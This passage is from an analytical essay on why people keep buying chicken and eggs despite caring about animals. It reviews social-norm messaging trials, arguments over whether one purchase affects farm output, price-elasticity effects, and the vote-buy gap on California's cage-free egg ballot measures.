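| 22 British store restaurants | 2022 | 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to +1.6) |
| 25 British workplace cafeterias | 2025 | −2.2 points (−7.3 to +2.9) |
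| Seven British university cafeterias | 2025 | Lower odds of a vegetarian purchase |
| About 45 German burger restaurants | 2026 | About +1 point |

Sparkman himself led the four American experiments. One of the three experiments with a positive estimate took place at lunchtime in the Italian restaurant where the message backfired at dinner. The university trial was not randomized. For the German trial, the newsletter post describes the company assigning restaurants by region, whereas Faunalytics' *Marketing Plant-Based Meals Using Dynamic Social Norms* describes random assignment.

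A defender of dynamic norms could object that few customers read the signs in these trials. Staff in the store restaurants often displayed the message inconsistently. In the workplace trial, 57% of the 155 customers interviewed had not noticed the materials, and only three could recall the message correctly. But if the 43% who noticed them had responded like the Stanford diners, vegetarian sales would have risen by about 5.6 percentage points (0.43 × 13), which is well outside the confidence interval. Aldoh and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than five seconds on the text, so inattention is a less convincing explanation for their result.

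The best evidence on the other side comes from a 2021 study, also by Sparkman and others, in which Americans read opinion pieces about the growing number of people cutting back on meat. Participants whose pieces encouraged them to cut back too reported eating 7% to 9% less meat over five months. But the pieces also described benefits to health, the climate and animals, and a follow-up with a representative American sample found no overall effect.

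Meta-analyses agree that the messages' average effect is tiny. A 2024 meta-analysis by Weikertová and others put the effect on preference for vegetarian meals at 0.07 standard deviations (90% credible interval 0.01 to 0.12). *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026) combined 79 studies of environmental behavior in general and found correlations of .03 to .10, so the messages explained at most 1% of the variation in outcomes. Messages about people in general worked better than messages about a specific group. The workplace posters had referred to customers' own colleagues because earlier research suggested that a closer group would have more influence.

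### Eating what companions eat

People at the same table seem to influence each other's food choices more than posters do. Einhorn studied both in seven German university dining halls. In three of them, posters claimed that two out of three students there ate a meat-free dish every day, and vegetarian sales did not change detectably. She also surveyed people eating together and found that, among 1,021 meat eaters, those with a larger share of vegetarians at their table were more likely to have chosen a vegetarian dish.

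People choose their friends, so those who already like vegetarian food might eat with vegetarians more often. Einhorn checked this by asking how often people usually ate meat. Meat eaters with vegetarian companions gave almost the same answers as other meat eaters (3.3 and 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 5). This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because people who eat meat equally often may still differ in how open they are to vegetarian food.

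Strangers seem to have some influence too. Hammami, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of social norms on vegetarian choices is moderated by intentions*, observed 1,037 diners at a Paris university restaurant, excluding vegetarians. Diners were more likely to take a vegetarian main course if the person ahead of them in the queue had taken one, but this pattern did not hold for starters. This study was also observational, so a tempting dish of the day could have attracted both people.

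Researchers can rule out such explanations by planting an actor at the table. *Social Modeling and Eating Behavior*, a review, describes an experiment in which people snacked on more vegetables when their companion ate a lot of them than when the companion ate few or none. But copying how much someone eats is easier than giving up meat. Hammami and colleagues had 37 women eat from a buffet either alone or with an actor who announced that she was a vegetarian. Women with little intention of becoming vegetarian ate less plant-based food when the actor was there, but they did not eat detectably more chicken.

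Helen may not know how much other people affect her. In Nolan and others' study of household energy use, neighbors' behavior influenced people more than the other motives examined, but people thought it influenced them least. If her assistant asks why she buys chicken, she may not think to say "because everyone does," even if that is true.

### Disapproval

Conformity could also come from fear of what others will say. Hammami and colleagues cite research in which people named a lack of support from family and friends, and prejudice against people who eat plant-based diets, as barriers to changing their diet. Vegetarians can provoke dislike without criticizing anyone, since just reading about one can make a meat eater uneasy. If Helen expects her relatives to roll their eyes at a nut roast, she may avoid serving one even if she doesn't share their dislike.

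This evidence concerns what people expect, and researchers have had little success changing food choices by changing who approves of them or who can see them. In two of Einhorn's dining halls, a vegetarian advocacy group set up a stand at the entrance, and the vegetarian share of sales fell slightly, from 40.6% to 38.4%. However, the campaigners were not the students' friends, so the students may not have cared what they thought.

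In *Food choice with increased visibility*, Dannenberg, Dini and colleagues tested the effect of an audience whose opinion should matter more, fellow attendees at an environmental economics conference. Half of the researchers who registered were told, before choosing their lunches, that their name badges would show their choices. They chose almost the same lunches as the other half. But the notice was easy to miss, and they chose at least six weeks before anybody would see the badges.

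In an experiment, Dannenberg, Klatt and Weingärtner found that telling first-year students what other students ate had little overall effect, whether or not others could see their choice. But according to the newsletter post, women responded much more to the norm than men did, especially when others could observe them, while men ate more meat. Perhaps the men faced a different injunctive norm, under which a man loses face by ordering salad.

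### Preferences that depend on other people

Suppose Helen tells her assistant, "I would give up meat if most people did." This is a conditional preference. What she wants to do depends on what others do, but the rule connecting the two stays the same. She might hold it because she doesn't want to be the awkward guest, or because she thinks it unfair to make a sacrifice that her neighbors don't. Her preference differs from calling meat "normal" to justify eating it, because it commits her to stopping if most people stop.

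Two societies with identical values can differ in whether most people eat meat, if many people in both follow a rule like Helen's. About 8% of British adults call themselves vegetarian or vegan. Suppose another 60% share Helen's rule. As long as only 8% abstain, that 60% will go on eating meat. If they all stopped together, 68% would abstain, the rule's condition would be met, and they would have no reason to start again.

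Helen's receipts can't distinguish her from a shopper who is indifferent to animals. Let *p* be the probability that someone with her rule buys chicken in a given week, and *q* the probability that an indifferent shopper does. By Bayes' rule, after *n* weeks of chicken,

odds that she has the rule = starting odds × (*p*/*q*)ⁿ.

While only 8% of people abstain, the rule never affects what she buys. If the two shoppers are otherwise alike, *p* equals *q*, so the ratio is 1 and 150 receipts do not change the odds.

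The assistant would learn more if it saw Helen shop in a place where most people had given up meat. If she kept buying chicken there, she didn't have the rule. If she stopped, she might have it, or she might just like to eat what everyone else eats. To tell which, it would help to see whether she also gives up a food when most people do so for reasons unrelated to animals, such as a fashion for avoiding potatoes.

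| Shopper | Most people eat meat | Most people have given up meat | Most people have given up potatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would spare animals if most people did | Buys chicken | Stops buying chicken | Still buys potatoes |
| Likes to eat what others eat | Buys chicken | Stops buying chicken | Stops buying potatoes |
| Indifferent to animals and to what others eat | Buys chicken | Still buys chicken | Still buys potatoes |

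Nobody seems to know how many people have a rule like Helen's and wait for a majority before they act. The failure of dynamic norm messages is only weak evidence that such people are rare, because news that a third of the country is cutting down gives them no reason to change. Aldoh and colleagues cite Dutch research by de Groot and others in which a message that 80% of the population was eating less meat had more influence than a message that 20% was. Einhorn also claimed a majority on her posters, which had no effect, but only about half of the diners she questioned had noticed them. Those who did may not have believed them, and the true share was between a third and a half.

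Helen can't easily move to a vegetarian country, but her assistant could offer her a conditional pledge. It would take chicken off her order only once four of the six households on her street had agreed to do the same. An indifferent shopper who likes chicken has a reason to refuse, but Helen doesn't if she means what she says and counts her street as "most people". The group has to be small enough that the pledge might take effect, because if she agreed to stop when half of Britain does, she wouldn't have to change anything for years.

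## Whether one purchase changes how many animals are farmed

Helen might be waiting for her neighbors because she thinks that giving up chicken on her own would achieve nothing. The bird in the chiller is already dead, the supermarket will sell hundreds more this week, and no farmer will hear that she bought lentils instead. Philosophers use the term causal inefficacy for the claim that one person's purchase makes no difference to how many animals farmers raise.

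If Helen believes this, she can buy a chicken every week without ranking its taste above the bird's suffering. As she sees it, the same number of chickens will suffer whatever she does, so her choice only affects whether she has a roast. She could also vote to ban the farm that supplies her chickens without contradicting herself, because a law would change what everybody buys.

Whether she is right depends on how farms respond to sales. In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson imagines two extreme cases. Chicken Demon is a worldwide monopoly whose billionaire owner enjoys torturing chickens, raises as many as he can, and sells the carcasses as a sideline. Chicken Angel hatches one extra chicken for each order it receives. Someone who cares only about consequences has a strong reason to boycott Chicken Angel but none to boycott Chicken Demon.

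### The expected-value reply

The philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan accept that most single purchases change nothing, but they argue that a few change a great deal. Suppose producers adjust their output in steps of 1,000 chickens, so that every 1,000th purchase leads them to raise another 1,000. Helen can't tell whether hers will be the 1,000th. Her expected effect is the average of the possible effects, weighted by their probabilities:

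1/1,000 × 1,000 + 999/1,000 × 0 = 1 chicken.

The size of the step doesn't change the average effect of one person's choice, because larger steps are less likely to depend on her but affect more animals when they do. In a 2004 version of this argument, quoted in Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Norcross supposes that Americans eat 25 chickens each per year and that the industry breeds 250,000 fewer per year for every 10,000 people who give up chicken. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, which averages out to the 25 she would have eaten.

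Norcross said he had no idea what the real numbers were. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, estimated a realistic step. A large American grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, so if the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay one delivery of birds by a day, the step is about 900 chickens.

The reply treats a 1 in 900 chance of changing 900 lives as being as important as the certainty of changing one. Helen may not. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, cite psychological research showing that people often round very small probabilities down to zero. But if Helen buys a chicken every week for fifty years, and each purchase has a 1 in 900 chance of triggering a change, she has about a 94% chance of triggering at least one.

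### Budolfson's T-shirt seller

Budolfson objects that the 1 in 1,000 figure assumes the shopper knows nothing about how close sales are to the next step. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts at the start of every month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbor burns the rest in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the following month.

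Buying a T-shirt matters only if other people buy exactly 18,000 that month, which is extremely unlikely given Richard's sales history. The expected effect of buying one T-shirt is therefore close to zero, whereas the reasoning about chickens would give each customer about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra T-shirts.

Budolfson thinks chicken is similar. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that passes its date and ends up as dog food, and he argues that this slack acts as a buffer at each stage of the supply chain. The buffers needn't be large, as long as shoppers can rely on them. He compares Helen to someone voting in an election where one candidate has a safe lead. He adds that if her purchase doesn't affect production, it doesn't increase the farms' revenue either, so she can't be complicit by supporting them financially.

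He is right that the existence of steps doesn't guarantee that one purchase has an average effect, and both replies to him concede this. But a purchase whose effect is well below average can still matter, as one of Michaelson's examples shows. A butcher orders a batch of 25 chickens whenever he sells 23 in a day. Helen buys one chicken, and the number the other customers buy varies like the total of two twelve-sided dice, so she makes a difference only when they buy exactly 22. Michaelson, who largely sides with Budolfson, concludes that the expected harm is far less than that of killing one chicken. However, two such dice total 22 in 3 of 144 combinations, so her expected effect is 25 × 3/144, or about half a chicken.

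The figure is smaller in an example from the philosopher Andrew Chignell. A fast-food chain orders a million chickens a month for just under 20 million sandwiches, and it cuts the order by 5,000 only if monthly demand falls below 19.9 million sandwiches, which hasn't happened in ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying twenty sandwiches, about one chicken's worth, still causes the chain to order more than 0.08 of a chicken on average. Buying them therefore does more harm than good if a chicken's suffering is more than about twelve times as bad as the twenty sandwiches are good.

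### What a shopper knows about the next step

McMullen and Halteman argue that Helen can't tell whether her purchase will matter just from knowing that stores have buffers. If a store has to run down its stock before it reorders, the stock only adds a step between her purchase and the order, and she doesn't know how close the store is to reordering. If the store always wastes a certain amount, the waste stays the same whatever she buys, and her purchase can still change the order.

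Isaacs and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with two invented supermarkets. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell, and ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell. ProdigalCo wastes far more, but when either store expects to sell one fewer chicken, it orders one fewer. Richard's T-shirt business is insensitive to sales because he prints the same number of shirts however many he sells, and the waste is only a result of that.

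McMullen and Halteman also point out that modern supermarkets record every sale and reorder automatically, and that profit margins on food are too low for anyone to waste much meat for long. They add that even a purchase that doesn't trigger a new order brings the next one closer, because it leaves the store with one chicken fewer. A vote, by contrast, doesn't count toward the next election. Fresh chicken spoils within days, though, so this argument works better for frozen chicken, or for the sales figures a store uses to plan orders.

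Isaacs and colleagues' main argument starts from the combined effect of many purchases. They cite Norwood and Lusk's estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. Adding the purchases one at a time would give the same total, so each chicken bought would add an average of 0.76 chickens to the number raised. If the first purchase added almost nothing, some later ones would have to add more than 0.76.

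Helen's purchase should have roughly the same expected effect as the other purchases, because they would barely change conditions in her local store. A million extra chickens bought across the United States in one week would be fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells more than a thousand a week.

A second argument doesn't need this assumption. Even if chicken production jumps in large, widely spaced steps, nobody knows how many chickens Americans will buy this year precisely enough to tell where the next step is. Isaacs and colleagues assume that a well-informed shopper expects 9.6 billion and is about 95% sure the figure is within 20 million of that. Given this uncertainty and the 0.76 estimate, they calculate that buying one chicken causes farms to raise at least 0.68 of a chicken on average. They caution against taking the exact number literally. The minimum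 would be higher for a less well-informed shopper.

They also answer the claim that the effect of a single shopper's purchase gets lost in a long supply chain. If stores sent their orders to wholesalers by carrier pigeon, wholesalers sent theirs to farms by skywriting, and each method worked only one time in ten, only 1% of the changes in orders would reach a farm. But the same loss would apply to a million purchases, which would then add only about 10,000 chickens rather than 760,000.

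Both sides agree that farms would raise far fewer chickens if millions of people stopped buying them, and that Helen's next purchase will very probably change nothing. They disagree about the empirical assumption that an ordinary shopper knows enough about sales to be confident that they aren't close to a level that would change production. Richard's customers know this because Budolfson tells them Richard's sales history and printing rule. Helen knows neither for her supermarket, let alone for the wholesaler and farms that supply it, so McMullen and Halteman, and Isaacs and colleagues, have the better case.

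There are exceptions. A store employee who knows exactly how her branch orders chicken may be able to tell that one packet won't matter. And if a government bought up all the unsold chicken to support farmers, even a large boycott might leave production unchanged.

### How a fall in price offsets part of the effect

Norwood and Lusk's estimate is below one because when some people buy less chicken, the price falls slightly and other people buy a little more. The share of the reduction that remains depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *es*, is the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *ed*, is the percentage change in how much people buy after the same price rise, and it is negative because they buy less.

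Suppose some shoppers cut total demand by *x* percent, and the price falls by *r* percent until sales match production again. Farms then produce *es* × *r* percent less, and the remaining demand rises by |*ed*| × *r* percent. Together these two responses have to make up for the original cut:

(*es* × *r*) + (|*ed*| × *r*) = *x*.

So *r* = *x*/(*es* + |*ed*|), and

fall in production = *x* × *es*/(*es* + |*ed*|).

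For chicken, the estimate of 0.76 means that supply is about three times as elastic as demand (0.76/0.24 ≈ 3.2). For example, if a 1% rise in price made people buy 0.5% less, it would have to make farms produce about 1.6% more. A 1% cut in demand would then lower the price by about 0.48%, so farms would produce 0.76% less and other shoppers would buy 0.24% more.

Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) show in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* that a single shopper can't ignore how other people respond to the price change she causes, even though that change is tiny. In a market with twice as many people, she moves the price half as much, but twice as many people respond. Their combined response therefore doesn't shrink as the market grows, and the formula applies to one household as well as to a large group.

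If Helen stops buying her weekly chicken, the effect over a year depends on how easily farms can change their output:

| How farms respond to price | Share of the reduction that survives | Fewer chickens raised if Helen buys 52 fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Output is fixed | 0 | 0 |
| As in the American estimate | 0.76 | About 40 |
| Output adjusts fully at constant cost | 1 | 52 |

Some of Budolfson's evidence is really about the first row. He says that American ranchers who rent public land tend to raise as many cattle as their grazing permits allow, whatever the price of beef. If that were true of all meat, neither Helen's boycott nor one by a million people would reduce the number of animals farmed.

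McMullen and Halteman think the long-run answer is close to the last row. A typical farm may keep its sheds full when prices fall, but the least profitable farms lose their contracts or close, so total production falls. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this long-run response well for particular kinds of meat. The British figure could also differ from the American one, but unless output is nearly fixed, each chicken Helen doesn't buy reduces the number farmed by a substantial fraction of a chicken.

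Switching to better chicken may achieve less than giving chicken up. If farmers can't quickly raise more free-range birds, the £11 chicken Helen buys leaves one fewer for other shoppers, and one of them may buy a £4 chicken instead. In an extreme case that Kaufmann and colleagues analyze, everyone else sees two products as interchangeable and buys whichever is cheaper. One person's switch to the less harmful product then does no good, because someone else switches the other way. Free-range chicken isn't such a case, since people already pay much more for it, but other shoppers' switching could still cancel some of Helen's effect.

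Another worry is that almost any spending supports chicken farms. The philosopher Ted Warfield points out that some of the money Helen pays for her phone goes to employees who eat chicken. McMullen and Halteman estimate that a $100 phone bill adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs. Even with the least favorable figures they could find, spending $100 on chicken has 28 times the effect of spending it on something else.

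### What shoppers believe about their own effect

The inefficacy argument can explain Helen's purchase only if she believes it. If she has never thought about it, or thinks that each chicken she buys leads to another being farmed, the argument isn't her reason for buying, though it might still justify the purchase.

Kaufmann and colleagues asked 2,000 American consumers in October 2023 how a change in their own consumption would affect total world consumption. Each person answered about one of eight products or services, such as meat, fuel or clothing. Those asked about meat considered eating 100 pounds less a year. The sample contained more Democrats and college graduates than the country as a whole, but correcting for this didn't change the main results.

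Across all eight cases, 54% thought the total would change by exactly as much as their own consumption, and 38% thought it would change by less or not at all. Another 7% expected a larger effect, for instance because friends would follow their example. The share expecting less than a full effect ranged from 29% to 63% between cases.

Four of the cases, including meat, were about cutting consumption rather than switching products. In these, 43% of people expected less than a full effect, and 69% of that group expected none. So about 30% believed something like the inefficacy argument. Among those who explained why their effect would be reduced, some thought that others would make up for what they gave up: "Someone else would buy the meat I didn't buy and eat it." More said that they were too small to matter.

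On average, people expected about 72% of their own change to show up in the total. That is close to the estimate of 76% for chicken, but most people expected either a full effect or none.

The question about meat concerned a large reduction over a year. People might well be more skeptical that buying a single chicken has an effect, so the survey may understate how many believe in the supermarket that their choice makes no difference. But some of those who said they had no effect may have considered the question only when a researcher asked, or may have adopted the belief as another way of denying responsibility for eating meat.

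The belief would matter to many people if they held it. Kaufmann and colleagues also asked how much people would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm, such as poor animal welfare or carbon emissions. Half would pay only if this reduced the total harm, and 19% would pay just as much if it didn't. Some of the 19% said they would feel better for having tried or that paying was the right thing to do. Someone who thinks like this has a reason not to buy the £4 chicken even if buying it changes nothing.

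If people held back mainly because they doubted one purchase would make a difference, they should be much more generous when they know their money will have an effect. In Lusk and Norwood's experiment, the median bid to move 1,000 sows to pasture was one dollar, which suggests that most people are not much more generous even then.

Before Helen orders, her assistant could ask how many fewer chickens she thinks farms would raise if she stopped buying chicken for a year. If she says none, it could tell her that the best available estimate is about 40 and explain why. A smaller order the following week would suggest that her mistaken belief had been part of her reason for buying chicken. If she accepts the estimate and still orders as much chicken as before, the assistant should look for another explanation of why she buys it.

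Even if Helen can argue that her purchase makes no difference to how many animals are farmed, the company that designs the assistant can't. If its default settings led a million households to buy one chicken each a week when they would otherwise have bought none, the American estimate implies that farms would raise about 760,000 more chickens a week.

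## Why people vote to ban products they buy

Many people support laws against products they buy, and such a law changes what every household buys at once. In November 2008, 63.5% of California voters backed Proposition 2, a ballot measure against keeping laying hens in small cages. Yet *Putting the Chicken Before the Egg Price* (Malone and Lusk, 2016) reports that less than 10% of the eggs sold in the state had been cage-free or organic. The vote-buy gap is economists' term for the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who avoid buying it.

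The 2008 vote was less contradictory than it looks, because Proposition 2 restricted how Californian farmers kept hens, not what shops could sell. Bovay and Sumner (2013) point out in *Voter and consumer evaluation of restrictions on farm animal management practices* that the proposition would have had no legal force outside California without a second law, which state legislators passed in 2010. Someone could have voted for Proposition 2 and expected to keep buying cheap eggs laid by caged hens in other states.

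In 2018, California voters passed Proposition 12 with 62.7% of the vote, according to UC Law SF (2018). Starting at the end of 2021, it banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, wherever the farm was. Only 14% of the eggs Californians bought were cage-free, according to *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025). Woolley, who also used retail scanner data, puts the cage-free share at 25%, with another 5% of buyers choosing other premium welfare labels.

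Both estimates imply that many people who bought eggs from caged hens also voted for the ban. Suppose that voters shopped like everyone else and that everyone who bought cage-free eggs voted for the ban. Then about 47% of those who bought eggs from caged hens must also have voted for it if the cage-free share was 30%, as Woolley estimates ((62.7 − 30)/70), and about 57% if it was 14%.

### What might explain the gap

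In 2015 the economist Jayson Lusk asked Americans why Californians had voted against caging hens but bought eggs from caged hens. He reports in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* that, of those who gave an answer, 59% thought shoppers hadn't known what they were buying, 29% mentioned price, 17% said that people act as citizens when they vote and as consumers when they shop, and 11% said that cage-free eggs were hard to find.

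Ignorance and limited availability probably explain part of the gap. Malone and Lusk cite a study in which consumers thought that 37% of eggs came from caged hens, when more than 90% did. In the raw sales data that Vukina and colleagues used, 1,524 of the 3,519 Californian stores (43%) sold only conventional eggs.

Economists have other explanations. Voters and shoppers may be different people, since vegans can vote against cages but don't buy eggs. A yes vote may be only a gesture, because a single vote almost never decides the result. A weak-willed shopper might vote for a ban to stop herself from buying the cheap eggs. Or hen welfare may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they paid for it, and people may be willing to pay only if everyone has to. Lusk's respondents rarely if ever mentioned this last explanation.

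The gap between votes and purchases also occurs where guilt about eating animals can't explain it. Vukina and colleagues cite a 1976 referendum in which 64% of Michigan voters chose to require deposits on beer and soft drink containers, although returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases.

### An experiment with cookies

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment on this question with real food and money. Each participant first chose between a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. Participants then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the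 remaining options.

In the control condition, about 80% of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs then voted to ban such snacks. The researchers compared each person's vote with the same person's purchase, so the result can't be due to voters and shoppers being different people.

In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk reports that even among participants who got clearer information about which eggs were in which cookie, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of snacks bought. He concludes that ignorance explains only a little of the gap. This second comparison is weaker than the first, though, because people who chose the snack without animal products could vote for the ban without having bought a cage-free cookie.

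The participants also had something to lose from the ban. They had just seen the prices of both cookies, and 22% to 43% of those who bought a cookie before the ban, depending on the condition, bought none after it.

The researchers varied group size to test two of the other explanations. If a yes vote is a gesture, people should make it more readily when their vote is unlikely to count. One vote decides the result when the other voters split evenly. If those others voted at random, this would happen 37.5% of the time in a group of five and about 11% of the time in a group of about fifty. If hen welfare is a public good, people should also be more willing to support a ban that covers more cookies. Both explanations therefore predict a larger vote-buy gap in the larger groups, but the gap was larger in the small ones.

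This is a problem for the gesture explanation, but less so for the public-good explanation, because even fifty cookies contain only a few eggs. Someone who would pay to help millions of hens might see no difference between a ban covering five cookies and one covering fifty.

Lusk suggests that people may have different preferences when they vote and when they shop, although he calls this answer "perhaps not intellectually satisfying". If he is right, anyone trying to learn what a person values would also have the problem of deciding which set of preferences was the real one.

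### One hen or ten million

The public-good explanation makes that choice unnecessary, because the same values can lead a person to buy a product and vote to ban it. Suppose Helen's cousin Ruth lives in California and values sparing one hen from a cage at a thousandth of a cent a year. Switching to cage-free eggs would cost her $20 a year and spare one hen. A ban would also cost her $20 a year, but it would spare ten million hens, which is worth $100 a year to her.

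| Ruth's choice | Hens spared | What that is worth to her | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy cage-free eggs | 1 | $0.00001 | $20 |
| Accept a ban | 10,000,000 | $100 | $20 |

Ruth buys the cheap eggs and votes for the ban. She would support any ban that spared more than two million hens at that price. The $20 figure is realistic but high. Malone and Lusk estimate that Californian consumers lost between $400 million and $850 million a year after the first egg laws took effect, or about $10 to $21 per person. *Cost of Animal Welfare Regulation, Ballot Initiatives, and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, 2022) cites a projection that households would lose only $72 million a year from Proposition 12, or less than $2 per person.

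Ruth can accept that buying cage-free eggs spares a hen and still think that one hen isn't worth $20. Unlike someone who would give up meat if most people did, she would still buy the cheap eggs if every other Californian voluntarily switched to cage-free, because her own switch would still spare only one more hen. So a voluntary pledge wouldn't change what she buys, but a law would.

Ruth's concern probably doesn't grow in exact proportion to the number of hens. In the auction where people bid to move 1,000 sows to pasture, the median bid was a tenth of a cent per sow. At that rate, the typical bidder would pay $10,000 to spare ten million sows, which is hard to believe. But the argument requires only that sparing one hen is worth less than $20 to Ruth and sparing ten million is worth more.

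### The public-good model and the data

Vukina and colleagues turn this reasoning into a model of a whole population. Each person buys a dozen eggs, either from caged hens at price *p*₁ or cage-free at the higher price *p*₂. A dozen eggs is worth *u* to her. Every dozen from caged hens that anyone buys, including her, bothers her by an amount λ, measured in dollars. If *N* other people buy eggs from caged hens, her two options are worth

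caged: *u* − λ(*N* + 1) − *p*₁

cage-free: *u* − λ*N* − *p*₂.

The harm from other people's purchases, λ*N*, appears in both lines, so it makes no difference to what she buys. She chooses cage-free eggs only if λ is greater than *p*₂ − *p*₁. A ban removes all the harm and leaves her with *u* − *p*₂, so she votes for it if

λ > (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/(*N* + 1).

Vukina and colleagues found that cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 a dozen more than eggs from caged hens. A shopper would need a λ of more than $1.37 to buy the cage-free eggs. If a million other people bought eggs from caged hens, she would need a λ of only about 0.00014 cents to vote for a ban. A shopper whose λ is between those two amounts would buy eggs from caged hens and vote to ban them.

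To estimate the size of the gap, the model assumes that a fraction *r* of people don't care about hens at all and that λ is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *h* among the rest. In a large population,

vote-buy gap ≈ (1 − *r*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁)/*h*.

If 37% of people don't care and *h* is $1.76, the model gives a 63% vote for the ban and a 14% market share for cage-free eggs, much like California in 2018. The match isn't evidence for the model, since anyone can choose two unknown numbers to fit two facts, but it shows that a whole state could vote and shop this way without anybody being inconsistent. It is less plausible that everyone who votes no is almost completely indifferent to hens, as the model requires.

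Vukina and colleagues tested the model by matching votes with egg sales in 18,837 precincts, where the gap averaged 47 percentage points. As the model predicts, the gap was larger where cage-free eggs cost more relative to conventional ones. It was smaller where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a proxy for not caring about hens. A one-standard-deviation increase in right-leaning registration was associated with a gap about 11 points smaller, while an increase of the same size in the price difference was associated with a gap only about one point larger.

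Most rival explanations predict these results too. Conservatives tend to vote against regulation, and higher prices discourage shoppers from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reason for voting. The model also predicts that the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers, but a single statewide vote can't test this.

The public-good model also predicts a smaller gap where people differ more in how much they care about hens. Vukina and colleagues used differences in education as one stand-in for this and count the result as support. But their index is higher where residents have similar levels of education, so its negative coefficient means the gap was larger where residents differed more, the opposite of what the model predicts. Income inequality had the predicted effect on average, but not among precincts with unusually large gaps. The precinct data are therefore broadly compatible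 with the public-good explanation but give little reason to prefer it to the others.

### Whether voters knew the cost or cared about it

A skeptic can accept that someone like Ruth could exist but doubt that many voters are like her. Voters may have had little idea what the ban would cost. WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?*, a poultry trade article, compares egg bans to borrowing for schools and parks. Voters in the author's home states readily approve the borrowing, then reject the taxes needed to repay it. The article asks whether Californians would have voted differently if the ballot had shown the prices of caged and cage-free eggs.

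Voters did get some warning about prices. Woolley reports that the official guide sent to every registered voter in 2018 included an estimate of a 30% increase. That may have been too low, since Vukina describes a model that projected a 65% increase for the eggs that had been conventional.

Californians had also lived under the earlier laws before they voted on the stricter measure in 2018. Those laws took effect in January 2015, and Malone and Lusk estimate that they raised the price of a dozen eggs by $0.48 to $1.08, or 33% to 70%. Yet the 2018 measure won almost the same share of the vote as the one in 2008. If the 2008 measure had passed mainly because voters underestimated its cost, support should have fallen more. However, many voters may not have connected the higher prices with the laws, because bird flu also disrupted the egg market in 2015.

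The other skeptical explanation is that voters knew the cost but could ignore it. Suppose a man would lose $20 a year under a ban and doesn't care about hens. If his vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the result, voting yes costs him an average of 0.002 cents. He will vote yes if doing so makes him feel even slightly virtuous. Vukina grants that such a vote makes sense for him. Ruth's vote is just as unlikely to matter, but that reduces her expected benefit and her expected cost by the same proportion, so she also votes yes and her ballot looks the same as his.

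If people vote ethically because a single vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, they should do so more in larger electorates. Morton and Tyran found in their experiments that the share of ethical votes was unrelated to the size of the electorate. Together with the cookie experiment, this is fairly good evidence against the gesture explanation, although none of these experiments involved anywhere near the twelve million people who voted on Proposition 12.

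Woolley tested whether real voters responded to their own costs. For each of 19,061 precincts, he estimated how much the ban would cost a typical buyer of conventional eggs per year, minus whatever she herself would gain from better eggs. In a simple comparison, he found no relationship between this cost and the vote. That could be because shops charge more for cage-free eggs where people like them, and those people also like the ban. He therefore used only the differences in cost that came from supermarket chains' stocking habits in other places. With this method, he found that each extra dollar a year reduced support among buyers of conventional eggs by about 1.6 percentage points.

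People voting only as a gesture would have no reason to respond to a few dollars a year. But the result holds only if chains with many cage-free eggs don't cluster in areas where voters have other reasons to like or dislike the ban.

Woolley also estimated that the ban was worth about $20 a year to the median voter, of which about $17 was for the hens in general rather than for the voter's own eggs. As shoppers, people valued the cage-free label at a median of $0.11 a dozen, far below the average premium of $1.06. The $17 is the part of the estimate that the value of the eggs can't explain, so it includes any satisfaction people got from voting yes. The model also implies that 64% of Californians would support the ban, very close to the actual result, but this is a weak test because Woolley fitted the model to the votes.

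### What people would accept to bring cages back

In *Willingness to Accept to reduce animal welfare by removing the ban*, Sakeni, Penn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 egg buyers already living with the costs of a ban in California, Massachusetts and Nevada, after bird flu had pushed up egg prices. They reminded the buyers that state law required cage-free eggs and asked how much they would have to save before they voted to lift the ban.

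In Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?*, almost a third of respondents (32.5%) said they wouldn't vote to lift the ban however much it saved them. The researchers asked these people to guess how other residents of their state would answer, and included the guesses in the averages. *Willingness to Accept to Reduce Animal Welfare by Removing the Ban* (Sakeni, 2025), a master's thesis completed the following month, reports averages about a third lower.

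| State | Saving needed per dozen, conference paper | Saving needed per dozen, thesis |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1.71 | $1.12 |
| Massachusetts | $1.76 | $1.07 |
| Nevada | $1.85 | $1.27 |

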